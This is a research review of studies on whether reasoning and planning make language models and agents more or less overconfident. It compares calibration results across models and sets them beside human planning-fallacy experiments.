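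The model was estimating how sure experts are, and the score compares its estimates with the experts' ratings, not with true outcomes, so these percentages are not overconfidence gaps. A model could overrate the certainty of climate science and still estimate accurately how often its own guesses are right. The quoted rise also covers only the first few hundred tokens of a range that ran to 24,576, so it shows the effect of a little reasoning better than that of a lot. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to about 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

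Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models to estimate their chance of being right, which is much closer to a forecast of success. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, both accuracy and calibration improved as effort rose, although they write in their summary that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

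The averages combine opposite effects on ECE. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more. The claim that overconfidence grows holds best for questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini from low to high effort, and by 2 for Claude. Because all of these answers were wrong, ECE equals the mean stated confidence, so these figures are the increases in the models' mean confidence in wrong answers.

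A model can also show its confidence by choosing whether to answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and told most of them to answer only when sure. With more reasoning, accuracy mostly stayed flat, but several models gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. Two models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer, almost entirely because they declined more often.

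In one reasoning chain from gpt-oss-20b, the model guesses "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and then becomes nearly certain. Zhao and colleagues see confirmation bias in such chains. They add that wrong answers first appear earlier when reasoning effort is high, on average 17% of the way through the chain instead of 46%. But the high-effort chains were on average more than eight times as long, so 17% of a long chain is more tokens than 46% of a short one. The invented details are better evidence of confirmation bias than these percentages are.

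*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no clear effect. Models estimated quantities such as health statistics and gave a range for each. The ranges were wider at higher reasoning effort, as they would be if the models were more cautious, but the share of true values inside them did not change significantly.

### Confidence before and after solving

Asking a model for its confidence before and after it works on a problem more closely resembles how agents forecast their own success. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chance of solving a problem without attempting it. The models then worked through it step by step, and in a third prompt they were shown their answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Both estimates concern the same answer, so any difference in calibration comes from confidence, not accuracy.

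| Model | Problems | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

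On the same logic puzzles, solving the problem first made GPT much better calibrated and Claude much worse. Both changes are well outside the margins of error, which are between 0.04 and 0.06. Kale attributes Claude's result to false certainty created by long reasoning. That may be right, but a rise in ECE doesn't by itself show that confidence went up. Across 200 wrong answers that annotators examined by hand, confidence generally fell after solving. For answers with invented facts, it fell from 84% to 76%, still far too high for wrong answers.

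Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, which is short for a difficult logic puzzle. If Claude writes longer solutions than GPT, the cap would cut off more of its answers, and Claude would more often be judging incomplete solutions when it responds to the final prompt. The result may therefore reflect unfinished solutions more than the effect of reasoning.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models to state their confidence before and after thinking. Training rewarded each model for matching the first number to the share of its attempts at the question that were correct, and the second to whether that particular answer was correct. The two targets have the same average over many questions, so here too a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be the same before and after thinking.

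The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, became less confident on all four test sets, even when it was right. Its overall confidence can be calculated from its accuracy and the published averages for right and wrong answers. On GPQA, this fell from 89% before thinking to 59% after, against an accuracy of 58%. On SimpleQA, it fell from 88% to 45%, though only 5% of the answers were correct. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was less confident to begin with, and its confidence showed no consistent trend across the test sets. On trivia, it answered 63% of questions correctly and its confidence rose from 59% to 71%, so it went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

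These models had been trained to use their reasoning to judge their answers, so the results show what reasoning can contribute, not what an ordinary model does with it. The larger model's first confidence estimate was also nearly useless, because it was around 90% on every test set and hardly differed between questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. Almost any reassessment would have improved on it. Gemini's 99% forecasts for coding tasks, which later fell sharply, had the same weakness.

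### Agents told to plan in Minecraft

*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether planning affects an agent's confidence. Its agents attempted 30 Minecraft tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, and stated their confidence under different prompts. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis first. The Plan & Solve prompt told the agent to "devise a plan of actions" and then judge its confidence in carrying out each action and achieving the result.

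| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, chain of thought | ECE, plan | AUROC, plain | AUROC, chain of thought | AUROC, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| MineLLM | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| STEVE | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

All three models were better calibrated with a plan than without one, and their confidence separated successes from failures better. If planning generally made agents more overconfident, we would expect the opposite.

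The study is still weak evidence on overconfidence before a task. It scored each task by averaging the confidence an agent gave at every step over five attempts, which mixes forecasts from the start with judgements made near the end. Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot show whether the agents became less confident. The comparison of prompts leaves out success rates, and an agent that plans may play better, which would narrow the gap between confidence and success without changing its confidence. The models are several generations old, two of them were trained specially for Minecraft, and with only 30 tasks a difference of a few hundredths in ECE means little. The improvements of 0.10 to 0.17 over the plain prompt are harder to dismiss.

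### The studies compared

| Study | What varied | Task | Confidence measure | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Direct or step-by-step answer | Multiple-choice exam | Probability of the chosen letter | More confident, especially when wrong | ECE up 0.02 to 0.15 where the answer stayed the same |
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary or reasoning model | Facts, maths, science | Stated, ten levels | Better calibrated | 33 of 36 comparisons |
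| Guan and colleagues | Short or long chains | Problems with many solutions | Stated, 0 to 100 | Less confident | ECE down by at least 18% |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Reasoning budget | Guessing experts' certainty | Predicted expert rating | More confident | 6% to 21.3%; 15.6% to 35.6% |
| Mei and colleagues | Low, medium or high effort | Five question sets | Stated, 0 to 100 | Better calibrated on average, more confident when wrong | ECE on lasting errors up 2 and 7 points |
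| Zhao and colleagues | Effort or budget | Factual recall | Willingness to answer | Mixed, more often up | Wrong answers on SimpleQA from 12 points down to 25 up |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | Effort | Estimating quantities | Stated ranges | No clear change in coverage | p = 0.25 |
| Kale | Before or after solving | Trivia, maths, logic | Stated, 0 to 100 | Mixed, mostly better calibrated | ECE from 0.20 down to 0.13 up |
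| Finlay and colleagues | Before or after thinking | Facts, maths, science | Stated, after training | Larger model less confident, smaller one mixed | Down 10 to 43 points; from 9 down to 12 up |
| Yu and colleagues | Plain, reasoning or planning prompt | Minecraft | Stated at each step, averaged | Better calibrated | ECE down 0.10 to 0.17 with a plan |

### Whether the reasoning considers alternatives

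One way to reconcile these results is that reasoning lowers confidence when it considers rival answers and raises it when it argues for only one. Yoon and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 delete the alternatives and changes of direction from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning chains, then giving the edited chains back to the model. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 73%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.042 with the full chain to 0.161 with the edited one, compared with 0.150 with no chain. The pattern was similar on a second set of factual questions, where ECE was 0.195 with the full chain, 0.341 with the edited one and 0.359 with none.

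A one-sided chain was therefore about as bad for calibration as no chain. Deleting the passages where the model explicitly discussed its own confidence made much less difference. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of chains that explore and backtrack. For GLM-4, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Most plans resemble the edited chains in that they describe one route, with each step leading to the next. If the result carried over to agents, such a plan would leave an agent about as overconfident as before, while a plan that weighed several routes would help. The Minecraft experiment offers a rough check, because another of its prompts asked for several possible plans with a probability for each. Asking for alternatives is evidently not enough, since this prompt gave a slightly higher ECE than a single plan for GPT-4V (0.17 against 0.15) and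 a clearly higher one for STEVE (0.35 against 0.26).

This explanation also does not account for the effect of extra effort. The models that became surer of their wrong answers in the effort studies were reasoning models too, so their chains presumably already contained alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues lengthened chains by adding "Wait," at the end, calibration did not reliably improve. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training models to think makes them test more hypotheses and express more uncertainty. But this uncertainty was often either unrelated or negatively related to whether the answer was right. A negative relation is useful because doubt should accompany errors, but where there is no relation, the expressed doubt reflects only writing style.

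Wording may also affect confidence independently of content. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that particular word sequences in the reasoning raise confidence, and tested this by prompting models to use them. Deleting a rejected alternative from a chain also deletes its wording, so the editing experiment cannot fully separate the effects of content and wording.

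Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model, asked it to find flaws, and then asked for a new confidence rating. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. When they asked models to think about uncertainty without mentioning flaws, average expected calibration error rose slightly.

### Whether thinking can solve the task

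Reasoning can work out a product or a proof, but it can't work out the birthday of a minor poet. Zhao and colleagues put this in terms of information theory. Suppose A is a fact that nobody could infer from other facts, M is the trained model, and Y is its answer after any amount of thinking. Y depends on A only through M, and processing cannot add information, so

information in Y about A ≤ information in M about A

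More thinking may help a model retrieve knowledge it has stored, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. Because this limits accuracy without limiting confidence, the gap between them widens if thinking raises average confidence more than accuracy on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

The split between GPQA and SimpleQA fits this well, and so do Kale's results for maths, where both models were better calibrated after solving, and for trivia, where almost nothing changed. Access to evidence had a much larger effect than thinking in the climate study: with a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 88.3% of the labels correctly, up from 45.0% at its best reasoning budget. (The reports are public, so the searches may have found the labels themselves.)

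But solvability mostly explains changes in accuracy. The reasoning models in Yoon's study were better calibrated on factual questions, where solvability predicts no benefit from thinking, and their accuracy hardly improved. A model that recalls three plausible names has reason to be less confident, even though it is no closer to the right one. Claude's result on logic puzzles is an exception in the opposite direction, since thinking should help with those.

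Planning can reveal obstacles that are already visible in the code, but it is less likely to reveal those that appear only once the agent acts.

### How the studies measured confidence

The clearest evidence that reasoning raises confidence comes from the probabilities models assign to answer letters. After a model has written several steps in favour of option b, "b" is the natural next letter, so its high probability may show only that the model is continuing its argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) used the same measure and found that reasoning induces overconfidence in models that take images as well as text. Asking the model separately how likely its answer is to be right at least allows it to give a low estimate despite its reasoning.

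Most of the favourable results came from measuring stated confidence, but so did some unfavourable ones. Stated confidence rose with effort on errors that persisted, and Claude's became less well calibrated on logic puzzles. The measure is also confounded with the type of model, because the exam study used letter probabilities from ordinary models, while the main favourable study reports better stated confidence in reasoning models. Recording both measures after the same reasoning chains, for both types of model, would separate the two effects.

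For agents, studies of stated confidence should count for more, because a finished patch has no answer letter whose probability can be measured, and people act on the number the agent states. However, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that a stated probability is also text the model writes after its reasoning, and it may reflect how fluent that reasoning was.

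## How a model's own text can raise its confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. A plan could therefore raise an agent's confidence without adding any new information. Suppose an agent has to fix a login error and starts its plan by attributing the error to a session timeout. The next steps follow from that diagnosis: find the setting, change it, add a test. The agent doesn't include a step to check whether the timeout is really the cause, because the natural continuation of a plan is its next step. When a user then asks for the chance of success, the agent's answer depends in part on a page of steps that are consistent with each other.

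This explanation holds only if the agent commits itself early, writes later text to fit that commitment instead of testing it, and states a higher confidence score because the text is consistent. The third condition is the hardest to establish because the best evidence concerns a different kind of confidence.

### Confidence in the words of an answer

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith tested four vision-language models on four sets of questions about images, comparing direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought. One measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, rose with reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model answered "3 inches" when the correct length was 2, and its confidence rose as the reasoning converged on the wrong figure.

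Expected calibration error (ECE) for this measure got worse in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, ECE rose from 0.047 without reasoning to 0.200 with it. Accuracy barely changed (from 63.7% to 62.6%), so the increase in ECE came almost entirely from a change in confidence.

Welch and colleagues argue that the reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it. To test this, they masked every exact mention of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The 3,900 test questions came from OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge and have short answers. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Masking raised this score from 0.14 to 0.48, close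 to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

On MathVista, masking the answer helped much less (from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 for direct answers), presumably because a calculation can imply its result without stating it. These scores measure only ranking, so they don't show how far the probabilities fell.

The effect was most extreme in an experiment where Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about and answered each of 200 MathVista questions several times in one conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in view. From the second answer on, the model assigned its answer a probability close to 1. Welch and colleagues say that accuracy did not improve, but they give no figures.

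### Why this differs from a stated probability

Like the letter probabilities in the exam study, the probability of an answer's words may show only that the answer follows from the reasoning. A different chain might have led to a different answer just as firmly. The chance that the model gives answer a, before it has written any chain, is

chance of a = sum over possible chains of (chance of writing the chain) × (chance of a after that chain)

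Suppose six chains out of ten conclude "3" and four conclude "2", and each makes its own conclusion 99% probable. After any single chain the model looks 99% confident, but it answers "3" only about 60% of the time. That 60% isn't necessarily the chance that "3" is right, but it reflects the disagreement between the chains. This explains why reasoning improved the ECE of another measure in the same study, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, in all 16 combinations.

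Welch and colleagues came closest to measuring a stated probability when they asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Reasoning did not systematically inflate this measure of confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all four models on the two datasets that require the most reasoning, and rose for all four on OK-VQA. But accuracy on OK-VQA fell, and for three of the models it fell by nearly as much as ECE rose (by 4, 6 and 11 points, against 5, 8 and 12). Worse answers could therefore explain most of the increase in ECE there.

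This is reassuring about stated confidence, but the test doesn't cover the case that matters most for planning, where an agent forecasts its success with the whole plan still in its context. The follow-up prompt contained the question, the image and the answer, but not the reasoning behind the answer.

A model's stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Six measures built from the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the model's internal activity just after the end of the answer explained 38%. When they blocked the model's attention to the question and answer as it gave its rating, the ratings changed no more than under a control intervention. Blocking attention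 to the position just after the answer changed them about twice as much.

The model therefore seems to form a judgement of its answer as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve that judgement when asked about its confidence rather than reread everything in view. Earlier text could still shape the judgement, and in a reasoning model the researchers also found information about confidence spread along the chain of thought. But their main experiments used answers of a few words with reasoning switched off. A plan has no answer at the end to evaluate, so it is unclear whether an agent forms a similar judgement about its chance of success.

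### When the model sees its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether a model's own text raises its confidence. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then answered the same question again. In the second round, the researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". With no new information, the model's average confidence was 0.001 too high when its first answer was hidden and 0.210 too high when it was visible.

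The model also changed its answer less often when it knew the answer was its own (13% of the time) than when the researchers told it that the visible answer came from another model (33%) or hid the answer (31%). If the same holds for plans, an agent should be more confident after reading its own plan than an outside assessor would be after reading the same text. This could help explain why Sonnet grew more confident as it worked while outside assessors grew less confident, though it does not fit the agents in the household simulator.

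Confidence in this experiment was again a token probability, and the test with another model's answer measured only whether the model changed its answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence instead. When a model only rated its confidence, the internal pattern associated with high confidence partly matched the one associated with accuracy. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions. Combining the tasks apparently makes the rating a worse guide to accuracy, but this result does not show that it raises the rating.

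### The lock-in model and its data

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath turn the explanation into a formal model. A language model first draws a hypothesis. It then writes a chain of thought in which every token depends on that hypothesis and on the text so far, and finally it gives an answer and a confidence based on the chain. They assume that confidence grows with the share of tokens that support the hypothesis, and that this share grows as the chain gets longer. The answer is right only if the first hypothesis was right. If a share e of first hypotheses are wrong, then

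overconfidence gap = mean confidence − (1 − e)

With e at 0.4, accuracy stays at 0.6 however long the model reasons. If reasoning raises mean confidence from 0.7 to 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.1 to 0.3. This result depends on the assumption that reasoning never corrects a mistake, which is plainly too strong. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models can revise their hypotheses partway through.

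The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four prompts, each requiring more reasoning than the last. Each mean confidence in the table is the published accuracy plus the published gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Gap | Mean confidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
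| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy halved from no reasoning to heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Confidence rose by only 3 points, while accuracy rose by 28. The model was already about 95% confident before it wrote any reasoning, so lock-in could explain little of its confidence. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the theory. Accuracy fell by 8 points there and confidence rose slightly, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a sample this small.

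The ECE figures can't be right if they come from the same responses as the gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap. With no reasoning, ECE should be at least 0.493, not 0.044. The paper's text also gives a mean confidence of about 0.984 for heavy reasoning, which agrees with the gap, so the error is probably in the ECE column. Even if the published ECE values are correct, they rise and then fall, while the theory predicts the opposite.

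Only 574 of the 1,368 responses (42%) were usable. The rest included refusals, answers that broke off early and confidence expressed in words such as "moderately confident". Hiremath and Hiremath point out that unsure answers may have been more likely to be excluded, which would make the model look more confident than it was. They ran a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. They give one example that looks like lock-in, in which the smaller model accepted a faulty syllogism with full confidence both without reasoning and after light reasoning. But 10 of the 11 confident errors they list occurred without reasoning.

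The theory also implies that confidence should rise with chain length. Welch and colleagues found the reverse for every measure they used. So did Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, for the stated confidence of one model. The correlation between length and confidence was −0.41, and still −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* found no consistent relationship between the two. Hard questions produce long chains, so these correlations don't rule out lock-in, but they make it unlikely that the amount of text itself raises confidence.

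### High confidence by default

Llama's 95% confidence before any reasoning suggests another explanation, that models give high numbers by default. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce these high numbers. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, gave short answers to factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99, without a plan or chain of thought. Most of the models' tendency to give high numbers came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections removed 74% to 79% of this tendency. The important components were largely the same across the question sets.

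These components barely respond to whether an answer is correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen output "architect". The researchers replaced this and other confident errors with the right answer (here "politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") and a nonsensical one ("board game"). All three replacements lowered the preference for high confidence by similar amounts. The fault is the high initial confidence in the wrong answers. The drop itself is not a fault, since a sensible forecaster would also prefer its own best guess to the alternatives. The researchers had also selected cases in which substituting the right answer lowered confidence, and in other cases the substitution raised it.

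Zhao, He and colleagues then altered the ten most important components while the models gave their ratings, either by replacing each component's output with an average or by subtracting part of the activity associated with overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best settings cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. The improvement was smaller on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. They do not report AUROC, so the altered models may have become less confident about everything without getting better at spotting their errors.

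Much of these models' overconfidence was therefore present by default and not caused by planning. Larger agents may differ, but the coding models that gave percentages without any reasoning were also overconfident.

The habit of stating high confidence also appears in models that reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three reasoning models answer maths problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models stated high confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The models always reasoned before rating themselves, so this result alone cannot show how much of their confidence came from habit and how much from reasoning.

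The habit is also hard to train away. When Wang and colleagues rewarded one of the models for calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. They prove that the training signal for a confidence value is weaker the less often the model outputs it, so a model that almost never outputs 0.2 has little chance to learn when 0.2 would be right. After this training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

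### What the mechanism predicts for plans

If a model's own text does raise an agent's confidence, the content of a plan should matter more than its length. For example, two equally long plans for the login error might both treat the timeout as the likely cause. One contains detailed steps for the fix. The other includes a damaged cookie as a second possible cause, along with the test result that would show the first diagnosis was wrong. The second plan should inflate confidence less, because it is less committed to one diagnosis and it puts reasons why the fix might fail in the model's context.

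The closest evidence from reasoning chains supports this, since deleting the alternatives from a chain removed its benefit for calibration. Gemma's response to advice also supports it. When Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and told it that another model disagreed, its confidence fell by about 2.6 times as much as the advice justified, while agreement raised it by only about 1.1 times the justified amount. A single objection might therefore outweigh several supporting steps. But the objection came from another model with a stated accuracy, and an agent may give less weight to a risk it lists itself. In the long engineering tasks, models that named the risk of poor generalisation still overestimated their scores by just as much.

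The masking experiment also suggests that a plan containing a claim about its result ("this will fix the login error") should raise confidence more than the same steps without that claim. Either effect would be hard to detect in an agent whose forecasts already start near 99%, as Gemini 3 Pro's did.

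## Planning and optimism in people, and agents' forecasts of their own running time

Psychologists have run experiments that change how people plan and then ask them for forecasts. Almost nobody has done this with agents. The human results are useful but indirect evidence about agents' overconfidence, because most of the experiments asked people when they would finish a task rather than whether they would succeed at it. These two forecasts can err in opposite directions.

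### The planning fallacy and the two views

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe it as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, held by someone who knows that most similar projects ran late. A student who remembers handing in nearly every paper late and still expects to hand in the next one early is committing the fallacy, while one who underestimates how long a first thesis will take is simply optimistic. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they had expected.

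Kahneman and Tversky explained the fallacy by the information people use. Singular information concerns the task at hand, and distributional information concerns how long similar tasks took. The inside view rests mainly on singular information, and the outside view on distributional information. For the login error, the inside view is a list of files to change and tests to run, while the outside view is the share of past authentication bugs that the agent managed to fix. Planners have the details in front of them and tend to neglect the record. Scientists and writers, Kahneman and Tversky wrote, are "notoriously prone to underestimate the time required to complete a project", even after missing many of their own schedules. (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008) quote the passage in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*.)

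*On the psychology of self-prediction* gives two reasons why the inside view tends to make people optimistic, although it could in principle make them too pessimistic. Imagined scenarios leave out the many other ways that events could unfold, and people may favour information that supports the conclusion they want. An agent's plan could easily have the same omissions, but it is much less clear whether an agent has anything like a desire to finish early.

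### What students forecast and what they thought about

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. The students' best guess averaged 33.9 days. Their average estimate was 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as poorly as it could. They took an average of 55.5 days, about a week longer than their worst-case estimate. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half by their worst-case date.

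Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Assuming the worst removed most of the bias but did not improve accuracy. Worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 23.2 days in either direction, and best guesses by 22.6 days.

These are all forecasts of time. In two further studies, Buehler and colleagues also recorded something close to a stated probability of success. Students named a project, predicted when they would finish it, and said how certain they were of finishing by then.

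| Projects | Mean certainty | Finished by the predicted time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (second study) | 74.1% | 37.1% | 37 points |
| Non-academic (second study) | 69.9% | 42.5% | 27 points |
| School projects (third study) | 83.5% | 43.6% | 40 points |

These gaps are about as large as the gaps for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 before they started work on SWE-bench Pro. Asking for probabilities more explicitly did not help. In 1995 the same researchers asked students for the dates by which they thought they had a 50%, 75% and 99% chance of finishing. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates.

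Success in these studies means finishing by a date the student chose, so a student could close the gap between confidence and success by choosing a later date, without becoming less confident. An agent can't do this when hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. Optimism about time is almost the same error as overconfidence about success in people, but the two are separate in agents.

Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. In the 67 usable recordings, on average 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, 3% were about possible problems ahead, and 7% were about past experiences, nearly all of them successes.

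The students planned forward and ignored their past delays, but this doesn't show that planning made them optimistic. Those who finished on time were not significantly more likely to mention the past than those who finished late, but there were so few mentions that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

The next experiment varied what 123 students thought about before predicting when they would finish a computer tutorial. The tutorial took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The control group only made the prediction. Another group first recalled how far ahead of deadlines they usually finished such assignments, and were told to keep this in mind. The last group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on experience, in which that happened.

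| | Control | Recalled the past | Recalled and connected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Mean absolute error, days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering past finishing times made no significant difference on its own. Students reported that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted they would finish this assignment well before that. Connecting their past finishing times to the forecast removed the average bias, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, because they were now too long about as often as too short. Lowering all of an agent's stated probabilities by the same amount similarly shrinks the overconfidence gap without changing AUROC.

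It is unclear which part of the instructions removed the bias. Only 12.5% of the last group mentioned past experience among their thoughts while forecasting, and their forecasts did not correlate with their usual finishing times. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise taught a general caution about unforeseen obstacles, but call this speculative. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues point out in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000) that these students had also written an alternative scenario, which might have removed the bias by itself.

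### Experiments that change the plan

Buehler and Griffin (2003) provide the most direct evidence that planning makes people more optimistic. They found that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can worsen the optimistic bias in their forecasts of when they will finish. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite this result and add that planning seems to affect predicted finishing times more than actual ones, which would mean that most of the added optimism is error.

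*The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports a similar result, also for time forecasts. Among 151 participants, those in a mindset of planning how to reach a goal predicted shorter times than those in a mindset of weighing whether to pursue it. In a second study with 78 participants, the effect appeared again when motivation was low.

But planning can also change what people do. Koole and van 't Spijker (2000) had people decide exactly when, where and how they would carry out a task. This made their forecasts of finishing time more optimistic, but they also started sooner and were interrupted less often. Brunnermeier and colleagues list this among the few methods that eliminated the bias, which it did by reducing the time people actually took. Researchers who recorded only the forecasts would have concluded that the plans did harm.

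Wiese and colleagues tested whether the direction in which people plan a task affects their forecasts of when they will finish it. Some participants planned backward from the finished task to the present, some planned forward, and some planned without instruction about direction. In one study, 232 students imagined spending an afternoon preparing for a date at 8 pm. Those who planned backward expected to be ready 31 minutes early on average, compared with 43 and 45 minutes in the other groups. Backward planners also expected to finish closer to the deadline, by roughly a day or more, when the task was an imagined essay or a real project of their own.

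Their last study tracked real projects until they were completed. The table shows how many days before the deadline participants expected to finish and how many days before it they actually finished. It covers the 125 participants who had finished when the researchers contacted them two weeks later.

| | Backward plan | Forward plan | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2.82 | 3.91 | 3.00 |
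| Actual | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Bias | 0.18 | 1.93 | 1.21 |

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by making forecasts more realistic, and that it did not have a matching effect on when people finished. In their figures, the two effects look about equal. Backward planners predicted they would finish about two thirds of a day later than the other two groups combined, and they actually finished about three quarters of a day earlier. Neither difference is statistically clear on its own in this smaller sample, though the difference in forecasts was significant among all 187 people who made one. The table leaves out people who had not finished in time, whose forecasts were presumably the least accurate.

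Every participant in these four studies wrote a plan, so the studies compare kinds of plan and can't show whether having no plan would have been better or worse. In three of the four, backward planners reported more new insights, such as steps or problems they would otherwise have missed. Wiese and colleagues suspect that working backward disrupts the smooth story people construct when they plan forward. Consistent with this, Sanna, Parks and colleagues (2005) found that people's time forecasts were more optimistic when thoughts came easily. Language models produce fluent forward plans easily, so if ease causes optimism, agents should be highly prone to it.

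### Whether thinking about failure helps

An obvious remedy for optimistic forecasts is to make people plan for things going wrong. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked each of 81 students to describe a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing an assignment, and then to forecast when they would really finish. The realistic scenarios closely resembled the best-case ones. They included 0.48 future problems on average, compared with 0.13 in the best-case scenarios and 5.85 in the worst-case ones.

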